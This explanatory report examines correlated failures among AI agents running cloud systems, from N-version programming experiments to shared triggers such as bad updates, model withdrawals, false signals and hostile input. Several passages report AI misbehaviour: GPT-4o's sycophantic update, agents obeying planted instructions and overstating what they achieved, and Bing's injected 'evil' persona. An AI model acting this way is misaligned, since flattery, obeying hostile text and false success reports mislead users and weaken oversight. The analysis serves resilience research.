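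## How often different AI models make the same mistake

The example of a thousand companies approving one faulty repair is a worst case, because it assumes that all their agents would propose that repair. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the underlying problem "monoculture collapse", meaning that agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses. They list it among six main ways groups of agents fail. Experiments can measure how often it happens, and the classic one, from forty years ago, tested people rather than AI models.

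### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program to the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

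Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. To find how many joint failures independence predicts, let pᵢ be the share of tests that program i fails. The chance that no program fails a given test is

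P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that at least two fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁, or about 126 in a million tests. The actual number was ten times as high.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults occurred across both universities, so one teacher's habits can't explain them. Some programmers forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different result only in borderline cases, and this mistake made programs fail together on only eight tests. The same misconception can cause many joint failures or almost none, depending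 on the rest of the program.

Programs can fail together without any contact between their authors, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a model of this from earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two independently written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

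E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate if programs failed independently, and the second grows as inputs vary more in difficulty. Suppose two programs each fail 1% of the time on nine-tenths of inputs and 50% of the time on the rest. Each program's average failure rate is 5.9%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.35% of inputs, but the true figure is 2.5%.

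Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that Knight and Leveson had claimed the method may deliver less reliability than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and suggested that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared faults.

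### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) kept the specification, the 200 admission tests and the million random inputs, but replaced the students with AI models. The researchers ran 23 models through five agent products, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for one version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the admission tests.

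Most of the programs were again excellent, and 27 never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. That ratio depends heavily on one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without it, the expected number would fall to about 31, while the observed number would stay at 429.

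Most of the joint failures came from a single mistake in geometry. Two of the specification's fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them all, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this error wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

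The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs contain the circle error and fail on the same 419 inputs, while two other programs share a smaller fault that affects ten inputs. The circle error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent products, but none of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed on any of the million inputs.

The agents had fewer joint failures than the students, but each involved far more programs. Of the students' 1,255 joint failures in 1986, 551 involved only two programs, and the largest involved eight of the 27. Among the agents, nearly every joint failure involved 18 of the 48 programs. Systemic risk depends on how many programs fail at once. If each company relied on one of the agents' programs, about three in eight companies would fail whenever one of those 419 inputs reached them all. However, the comparison covers only one programming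 problem, and the 48 programs are less independent than programs written by 48 people would be, because each model could contribute up to three and many of the models are closely related.

### What a majority vote repairs

Ron and colleagues then combined the programs into every possible group of three and took each group's majority answer. Although the programs did not fail independently, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

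Most of that gain came from faults that few programs shared. The circle error accounts for an average of 157 failures per program (18 × 419 / 48), and the other faults account for 230. Voting eliminated almost all of the 230, but it reduced the 157 only to 131 because two faulty programs in a group of three outvote the sound one. If more than half of the programs had contained the error, voting would have made those failures more common.

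Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved perfectly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. Programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Operations agents will often face similarly extreme conditions in an outage, when load, delays and error rates are far outside their normal range.

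### Problems that every model gets wrong

Programs that fail on a few inputs in ten thousand are weak evidence about tasks on which models fail often. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 competition mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, an all-fail rate of 0.052. A Gaussian copula fitted to the joint errors of each pair of models predicted a rate of 0.023, or seven or eight problems. With only 17 events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.030 to 0.081, so the size of the excess is uncertain. An error in the answer key could also make it look as if every model had failed on a problem.

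Diversity still had value, because the best single model failed on about 54 of the 330 problems, and on 37 of those, at least one other model had the right answer. But it is hard to know which model is right on a given problem. Chen trained software to choose the best model for each question, on an easier mixture of tasks, and it achieved almost none of the possible gain.

All the models were more likely to fail the same question when it had no answer options. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, the 52 models tested never all got the same question wrong. When Chen removed the answer options and asked 79 such questions again, every model failed on the same ten. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is about three in ten million. An agent that repairs a cloud system cannot guess from a short list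 of options, so multiple-choice results probably understate how often such agents would all fail. On 63 hard programming problems, which are closer to an engineer's work, all 18 models tested failed on the same five.

Models that fail on the same question may still give different wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that 37 models all got wrong. On some, the wrong answers were about as scattered as random guesses, and on others every model chose the same one. In an outage, a thousand agents that each fail to repair their systems in a different way keep their own companies offline for longer. If they all send the same request to the same control plane, they may also break it for everyone else.

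Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

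### Do better models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones, even after accounting for shared companies and designs. Ross and colleagues saw a similar pattern among the 21 possible pairs of their seven trading models. They removed the part of each trade explained by mispricing and found that pairs with higher scores on general benchmarks had more strongly correlated trades. Capability and shared provider together explained 48% to 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the benchmark, and nearly all of the evidence was for capability rather than shared provider.

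Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. Their stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, and the most alike were pairs of weak models. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. They compared the number of tests that two programs both fail, O, with the number expected by chance, E, and divided the difference by its standard deviation:

Z = (O − E) / SD

Suppose there are ten tests. Two programs that fail the same five tests score 3. If one program fails five tests and a stronger one fails only one of those five, E is 0.5, SD is 0.5 and the score is 1. A strong model paired with a weak one therefore tends to look distinctive even when it fails only where the weak one does. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, but their measure ignores how often both are wrong.

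A better model also makes fewer mistakes, so joint failures can become rarer even if its remaining errors are more like its rivals' errors. Ross and colleagues warn that companies may see each model's error rate falling and overlook the rising correlation.

Agreement between agents is useful when their shared judgement is right. In a simulated market, every order the models placed after reading neutral commentary moved the price towards its true value. When every agent received the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high, only 42% to 68% of orders did so. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, did worst. Similar agents could likewise repair a thousand systems correctly if their monitoring data are accurate, but make the same wrong repair on all of them if the provider's status page is misleading.

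### Does changing provider help?

The shop and the bank could try to avoid shared mistakes by renting their models from different companies. In all the studies, using different models helps, but getting them from different companies seems to add little beyond that.

| What differs | What the study measured | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Chen) | Correlation of errors | 0.80 | 0.42 |
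| Provider, mixed questions (Chen) | Correlation of errors | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Provider, harder questions (Chen) | Correlation of errors | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Agent product (Ron and colleagues) | Share of pairs of faulty programs that fail on exactly the same inputs | 65% | 55% |
| Model (Nogueira and colleagues) | Share of the ideal gain that a vote of three achieves | 27% | 44% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other. The effect was not statistically significant in a third test, in which 20 models rated job applicants' résumés. Ross and colleagues also found no significant effect, but judging by their list of models, only about three of their 21 pairs could have shared a company. A test with so few pairs could easily miss an effect as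 small as the one on the leaderboards. The two studies' results are therefore compatible, and Kim and colleagues' deserve more weight because their sample was larger.

Models from different providers can also be closely related. On one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing.

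Knowing which providers made two models therefore gives only a rough idea of whether they will fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests a finer measure, which estimates how differently two models generate their answers. The chance-adjusted rate of shared failure was 0.167 among the least diverse fifth of pairs and 0.086 among the most diverse fifth. The most diverse pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half as large. A simpler measure, how much the models' answers differ in meaning, did not reliably predict shared failure.

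Using a variety of models may also be worth some loss of accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives an example in which a mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% answered a medical question correctly. A group averaging 81%, made up mostly of GPT models, got it wrong because the GPT models shared an error.

### Why these rates don't carry over directly to the cloud

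Every model in these experiments received the same task, whereas real agents work on different systems with different logs, instructions and permissions. These differences could make joint failures much rarer. The circle error, for example, affected 419 inputs in a million. Two programs with that error would both fail about 4,000 times in ten million tries if they always received the same input, but only about twice if they received separate random inputs. A shared weakness makes many agents fail together only when they face similar situations at about the same time.

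Giving agents different instructions may provide less variety than expected. Nogueira and colleagues tried three styles of prompt, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, and programs from different prompts were about as likely to fail together as programs from the same prompt. But a new style of prompt is a smaller change than another company's systems and data. Shared context can also make agents more alike. Ghanem lists the agent software, its standard instructions and the sources it searches as a separate route to shared errors. Two companies that accept the same vendor's default settings share all of these, whichever models they use.

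A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same agent may respond differently to the same alert on two occasions. This makes identical failures only slightly less common. In Chen's data, the errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean that the model always failed on the same questions. A thousand copies of one model therefore behave much more like one decision-maker than like a thousand independent ones.

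Researchers also disagree about how much agreement between models is too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the answer can change drastically with the baseline for independence and with the models and questions a researcher includes. A researcher who assumes every question is equally hard will attribute agreement to the models when it comes from some questions being harder than others. This objection has limited force for predicting outages because, as Knight and Leveson put it, what matters in operation is that programs fail on the same input, not why. It is much stronger against the claim that AI makes correlated failure worse, because human engineers also find the same problems hard. Testing that claim requires comparing people and agents on the same faults.

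### What is known about cloud repairs

Several studies have looked for patterns in how agents misdiagnose cloud failures, and some mistakes recur. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), for example, agents blamed the services that reported database errors instead of the database those services shared. Models in *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tended to repeat the symptom and miss the cause. One model attributed failed file uploads to a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database", but the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers.

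In both cases the models looked for the fault near its visible symptoms. This is worrying in a cloud outage because the symptoms appear in thousands of customers' systems, while the cause may lie in a service they all use. In that case, an agent that restarts or rebuilds its own healthy servers adds load without fixing anything.

Other work shows some differences between models. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran six open models through 48,000 simulated failures and identified 16 common reasoning errors. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) sorts wrong diagnoses into three families and finds that some depend on the underlying model. For example, one model may fixate on an early clue, while another invents a cause to fill a gap in the evidence.

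These studies show which kinds of mistake are common, but no published study seems to count how often different models make the same harmful change to the same broken system. That count is needed to estimate the risk of correlated failure. An experiment could measure it by giving many agents identical copies of a broken system. It would vary the model, the instructions and the system's layout separately, and repeat each combination to measure the effect of chance.

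They would also have to record what each agent changed, because a success-or-failure score can't distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that deletes a database. Recording only the agents' diagnoses would not be enough, since agents in *SREGym* still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of the cases they had misdiagnosed. The most useful result would be a distribution showing how often 10%, 50% or 90% of the agents make the same harmful change. The rate at which all agents fail would, on its own, miss errors like the circle error, which appeared in 18 of 48 programs.

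If a second AI checks the first one's repairs, the experiment should test that pair as well. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which harmful repairs get past both by the rate expected if the two failed independently. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful repair in 10% of incidents, and the checker misses 20% of harmful repairs that researchers plant independently. The expected rate is then 2% of incidents. If the observed rate is 6%, the ratio is 3, and the checker is three times as likely to miss the agent's own mistakes as planted ones.

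Measuring how often agents fail together takes many test cases when such failures are rare. If researchers ran a group of agents on all 90 of *SREGym*'s problems and never saw them fail together, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 3%, at a 95% confidence level. With the 20 tasks of Incident-Arena, the limit would be 14%. Companies that already run agents may have better data. Microsoft's logs, for example, could show how often agents on separate systems made the same wrong change.

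## Events that can reach many agents at once

A weakness shared across a fleet causes a joint failure only if something triggers it in many places at about the same time. Four kinds of event could do this: a bad update, the loss of a model, a false signal that many agents read, and hostile input such as a poisoned software package.

Insurers study events that can reach many agents at once because an insurer that could pay a thousand claims over ten years might not survive paying them all in one week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of simultaneous losses from AI agents into single points of failure, shared triggers and interactions. A shared trigger is an outside event that harms many companies even though none of them depends on another. Interactions are failures that arise from how agents respond to each other.

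| Event | Main category | Effect on agents | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad update | Single point of failure | They stop or act wrongly | CrowdStrike's file (2024), GPT-4o (2025) |
| Loss of a model | Single point of failure | They stop | Claude Fable 5 (2026) |
| False signal | Shared trigger | They act wrongly | Google's wiped storage cluster |
| Hostile input | Shared trigger | They act wrongly | Experiments and proofs of concept |

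Only the loss of Claude Fable 5 is a documented case of one event affecting AI agents at many companies. CrowdStrike's file crashed ordinary computers, the GPT-4o update affected a chatbot, and a script wiped Google's cluster. The table has no row for interactions because they can begin without an outside event, although they can also make each of the four events worse.

### A bad update to software

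CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. New versions of the program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Descriptions of new attack techniques, which CrowdStrike treated as data rather than code, went out faster because they were not released in stages and customers could not choose to delay them.

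The fault began on the slow route, in version 7.11, released in February 2024. That version included a 21-field template for attack descriptions, but the code that used the template supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the mismatch did no harm for nearly five months because every description sent out in that time accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never needed to read it. The company's 12 automated test cases also accepted any value in that field.

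On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a particular value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the file because the software was also written for 21 values. On each machine, Falcon tried to read the missing 21st value, ran past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, it reached Windows machines around the world that were online and running version 7.11 or later. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online.

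Staged release failed here because the defect and its trigger were released separately. The defect went through every stage without causing trouble, and the trigger skipped the stages. Customers who had stayed a version behind were not protected if their older version also contained the defect. The operating system did make a difference, since Macs and Linux machines kept running. CrowdStrike has since added stages and customer controls to the fast release route that the trigger took.

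An AI agent also has parts that are updated separately, including its model, standard instructions, tools and software packages. A bank might test each new model for weeks but install package updates automatically. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that smaller parts such as packages deserve attention. In its sample of faults, mismatched package versions or settings caused about 93% of the errors in installing an agent's packages. Most such errors would stop the agent from starting, which is easier to notice than a change in its decisions.

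### A bad update to a model

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a model update that changed decisions. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

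OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

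The small trial missed the fault because it measured whether users were pleased, and a flattering model pleases users. The crashes that CrowdStrike caused were obvious, whereas OpenAI needed about three days to establish that its model was giving worse answers. An operations agent with a similar fault might agree too readily when an engineer suggests the wrong cause for an outage. That would weaken human approval as a safeguard, because the engineer would take the agent's agreement as independent support.

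A trial can also miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Suppose an update makes agents mishandle region-wide outages, and a region has three of those a year on average. If they occur independently, the chance that a one-week trial includes one is

1 − e^(−3/52) ≈ 0.06

so the update would pass about 94% of the time, however carefully the company watched. It would then spread to the whole fleet and do no harm until the next region-wide outage, when every affected agent in the region would go wrong together. As at CrowdStrike, the defect would arrive gradually and the trigger all at once.

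A bad model update could spread more slowly if customers switch versions at different times. Companies that rent a model can often keep their agents on a specific dated version until the developer retires it, which forces everyone still using it to move.

### Losing the model altogether

A model can also become unavailable to every customer within hours. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable the models for every customer, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did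 so late that evening.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do everything the report described. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

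Companies that used the model had very different experiences:

- At GitLab, which runs a platform for software development, everyone who selected Fable in the agent chat got an error. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), its incident record, says users could get around the problem by choosing another model by hand.
- At Cosmic, which sells software for managing website content, agents switched automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. Spiro (2026), in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, says they had no downtime, though this is the company's own account and partly an advertisement.

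The withdrawal was a mild test because few companies could have come to depend on Fable in the three days it had been available, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Losing a model that had run its operations for a year would be harder for a company, especially if it no longer had enough engineers to take over.

A withdrawal of model access can reach every user almost immediately, and there may be no time to do it in stages. When the decision is commercial, notice can give users time to prepare. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) reports that on 29 August, OpenAI proposed to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. That gave Cursor, which has roughly one million paying users, 75 days to prepare.

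When an operations agent stops, the shop's servers keep running, much as they do when the control plane fails. The loss matters most if something else breaks while the agent is down. The number of companies exposed depends on their backups. Trout and colleagues say that most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider ready, and that each provider offers several kinds of model, which fail in different ways. But they also estimate that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so many companies' backups must come from the same few providers.

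Switching to a backup model can also cause agents to take wrong actions when they would otherwise have stopped harmlessly. The backup model may format its commands to tools differently, and a tool that doesn't recognise a command may do nothing without reporting an error. The agent would then treat a broken system as repaired. Switching also puts more of the running agents on the same model. Cosmic's agents joined those already on Opus 4.8 and stayed there after Fable returned unless customers moved them back.

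### A false signal that many agents read

Agents can do harm together even when their models are not flawed. Suppose the provider's status page wrongly reports that one zone is failing. The shop's agent reads the page and moves the shop's work to the other two zones, and the bank's agent does the same. Each decision would be sensible if the report were true. But if a thousand companies do this within a few minutes, their requests may overwhelm the control plane, and the other two zones may run out of capacity.

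Renting models from different companies wouldn't prevent this, since any competent model would draw the same conclusion from the same report. The false commentary in simulated markets misled trading agents in a similar way.

A shared signal makes false alarms coincide, even if it doesn't increase their total number. Suppose each of a thousand companies has its own monitoring, and each monitor gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. The companies then average 0.1 false alarms per hour in total, and if the monitors are independent, five or more companies will have one in the same hour about once in 1,500 years. If all the companies instead rely on a single feed with the same error rate, the average is still 0.1 per hour, but all thousand get a false alarm at the same time about once every 14 months.

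A true signal can have the same effect if the agents all misread it in the same way. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which three monitoring agents from one model family mistake a brief delay for a hardware failure and trigger an unnecessary failover. A majority vote among the three would not catch the mistake. Using different models could help here, unlike with the status page, because one of them might read the delay correctly.

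Both scenarios are hypothetical, but ordinary automation has failed in a similar way. In Google's disk-wiping accident, one program misread the same signal on every machine in a cluster. That program ran at a single company, whereas thousands of companies read a provider's status page.

False signals can spread within seconds, and staged release offers no protection because the signals don't arrive through a release. Differences between customers would help more. For example, an agent that tests its own servers before moving them would find them healthy. Human approval would slow the moves, but an engineer who checks the same status page would see the same mistake.

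Agents reacting to a false alarm can cause a real problem. If enough companies move into a second zone, it slows down, and agents there may treat the slowness as another failure and move again. Trout and colleagues describe a small real example of such a loop in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users prompted it to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to trigger again. According to Trout and colleagues, such episodes have not yet lasted long or caused catastrophic losses.

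### Hostile input

An attacker can create a shared trigger deliberately. They can plant instructions in text that agents read while working, such as a web page or a log, hoping the agents will obey them. They can also hide harmful code in a software package that many companies install. In both cases the attacker prepares the material once, and each company's own agent brings it in.

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), agents followed planted instructions in 11.1% of the runs that contained them, averaged over 16 models. At that rate, instructions that reached agents at a thousand companies would succeed at about 111 of them. The average doesn't show how those successes would be distributed. If a few models were responsible for most of them, nearly every company using those models might be affected while the others were not.

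The agents did worse when hazards coincided, as would happen if an attack came during an outage. In runs that combined planted instructions with technical faults and other hazards, agents caused collateral damage 20% of the time, compared with 1.5% in runs without hazards. In 61% of the combined runs, up from 27%, they also overstated what they had achieved. Such false reports could delay the discovery of an attack.

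In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) explain why an attack is worse than an accident. A bad update or an accidentally corrupted package arrives at a random time, but an attacker can choose the moment and the target. A large fleet is also a more attractive target if the attacker's gain grows with the fleet's size and the cost of the attack does not. Both authors work for the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own preliminary views.

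Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop, succeeds at 11% of the companies it reaches and earns $10,000 from each success. It would lose money against 500 companies, bringing in only $550,000, but would bring in $11 million against 10,000 similar ones. If those companies used agents with different weaknesses, the attacker might have to develop several attacks to earn as much.

Researchers have found weaknesses that could have let attackers reach many agents at once. One flaw could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Agentforce, a Salesforce product. But Trout and colleagues report that security researchers, not criminals, uncovered most of the documented vulnerabilities. They found only proof-of-concept attacks on weaknesses common to nearly all agents, and none of these attacks had persisted or caused a major loss.

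A poisoned package spreads as fast as companies install it, which may take minutes where installation is automatic and weeks where people review each version. Staged release would catch code that misbehaves immediately, but not code that activates later. Planted instructions don't go through a release process, and they could spread very quickly if each agent that followed them passed them on to others. Researchers have so far shown this kind of spread only in demonstrations.

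Trout and colleagues argue that rapid AI development reduces the danger, because companies replace much of the technology every few months and weaknesses don't survive for long. This helps against attackers, who need time to find and exploit a flaw. But companies that install every update quickly to close such flaws also have less time to notice a bad update.

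## Concentration and hidden dependence among cloud providers

An event that reaches many agents does the most harm when the systems they change also support other organisations. The fourth premise is that a few cloud providers run so many of these systems that a fault at one provider could stop a large part of the economy. The usual evidence for this premise is market share, which measures spending and so can miss an organisation's heavy dependence on a provider it has never paid.

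### What market shares measure

Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. AWS had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the analysts Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each.

The combined market share of the three largest cloud providers has barely changed. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. But the market has grown so fast that customers now spend about $102 billion a quarter with these three providers, up from about $41 billion in 2023.

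These shares can overstate dependence, because much computing still happens outside the cloud. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* estimated that 36% of all workloads ran in the cloud in 2025 and another 36% ran on companies' own premises. If cloud workloads were divided among providers as spending was, the top three ran about 23% of all workloads. Measuring by spending also gives extra weight to AI developers, because one company training a large model can spend as much as thousands of online shops.

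A provider's regions are also meant to fail separately. AWS has 39 regions, so a fault confined to one leaves most of its customers unaffected. However, a business with all its servers in one region depends entirely on that region, and providers rarely publish how their customers are distributed across regions.

In other ways, market shares understate dependence. Haranas doesn't name Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors to speed up traffic and block attacks, but a single failure there in November 2025 disrupted thousands of websites. Anthropic appears as a separate provider with 2% of the market, although it rents computing from larger providers.

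### The suppliers behind a supplier

The shop might rent its servers from Microsoft but rely on ten other companies for card payments, deliveries, logins and so on. Suppose each of the ten uses one cloud provider, chosen independently and in proportion to market share. The chance that at least one of them runs on AWS is

1 − (1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.95

and the chance that at least one runs on Google is 83%. Market statistics would count the shop only as Microsoft's customer. Not every supplier matters equally, of course. The shop can trade without its product reviews, but probably not without card payments.

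On 12 June 2025, a failure at one cloud provider took down products at another. Cloudflare kept settings and login data for many of its products in a store called Workers KV, part of which ran on another company's cloud. ThousandEyes' *Outage Analysis* identifies that company as Google. When its cloud failed, the affected Cloudflare products went down for all their users for 2 hours and 28 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). A business that used Cloudflare to manage staff logins could therefore have lost that service because of a fault at Google, even if it had no contract with Google. Cloudflare later redesigned the store.

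Researchers can measure some of these links from outside because a website's public records show which companies supply certain services. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) examined how the 100,000 most popular websites used three services: DNS, content delivery (which serves copies of a site from nearby machines) and the certificates that prove a site's identity. For at least one of these services, 89% of the sites relied on an outside supplier and had no alternative if it failed. The three largest suppliers of each service could affect between 50% and 70% of the sites. Counting indirect links, such as a certificate company's own DNS supplier, increased the reach of some suppliers by up to 25 times.

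The 89% probably overestimates how many sites would stop working, because many browsers still open a site when they can't check whether its certificate has been withdrawn. Dependence also varies by country. In *Each at Its Own Pace* (2023), Kumar, Asif and colleagues studied popular websites in 50 countries. The share that relied on a single outside supplier ranged from 5%, for content delivery in Costa Rica, to 60%, for DNS in China.

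Neither study's method can detect the database or payment system behind a website. Dependence on these systems is the hardest to measure, and it matters most here because they are the systems an operations agent is most likely to change.

### Four kinds of interdependence

Engineers faced a similar problem with power, water and transport networks long before cloud computing. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, sorted the links between such systems into four kinds:

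- **Physical:** one system needs the material output of another, as a data centre needs electricity.
- **Cyber:** one system needs information from another. A new cloud server can't start until the control plane has authorised the request.
- **Geographic:** one local event can damage both systems. The paper's example is a power line and a communications cable slung under the same bridge.
- **Logical:** the link runs through something else, often human decisions. Cheap petrol, for instance, can lead to crowded roads during a holiday.

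A fleet of AI agents running on the same model links otherwise unconnected companies in two ways. The first is a cyber dependence, because the agents all stop working if the model becomes unavailable. The second is closer to a logical link, because the companies make the same bad decision if the model misdiagnoses a fault. A second data centre 100 km away does not protect against either failure.

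Rinaldi and colleagues reserve the word "interdependence" for systems that depend on each other. For example, a coal-fired power station needs a railway to deliver its fuel, and the railway needs the station's electricity. Cloudflare's reliance on Google in June 2025 was one-way. The difference matters because when dependence is mutual, a failure can return to the system where it started and do more damage there.

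### How linked networks can collapse

In 2003 a blackout spread across Italy. Power station shutdowns disabled parts of the communications network that controlled the grid, and those failures shut down more power stations. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) used this blackout to motivate a mathematical model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*.

The model has two networks of equal size. Each node, or member, of one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own network. The failure then proceeds in steps:

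1. Some nodes in the first network fail at random.
2. Their partners in the second network fail.
3. This cuts other nodes in the second network off from its largest cluster, so they fail too.
4. Their partners in the first network fail, and the process repeats until no more nodes are lost.

Suppose that links within each network are random, with an average of k per node, and that a fraction p of the first network survives the initial damage. Let S be the fraction of nodes that still work at the end. For a single network with no partner,

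S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

and for the linked pair,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The term in brackets is squared because a node has to stay connected in both networks. With k = 4, the single network shrinks gradually and keeps a working core until the initial damage reaches 75% of its nodes. The linked pair collapses at only 39%, when the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from 31% to zero. A single network with the same initial damage would still have 54% of its nodes working.

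The abruptness is alarming because an operator who saw the pair cope with 38% damage would have little reason to expect total failure at 39%. But this abruptness results from strong assumptions. Every node in the model depends completely on one partner and has no battery, spare or repair crew. Three of the researchers showed later in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work without a partner.

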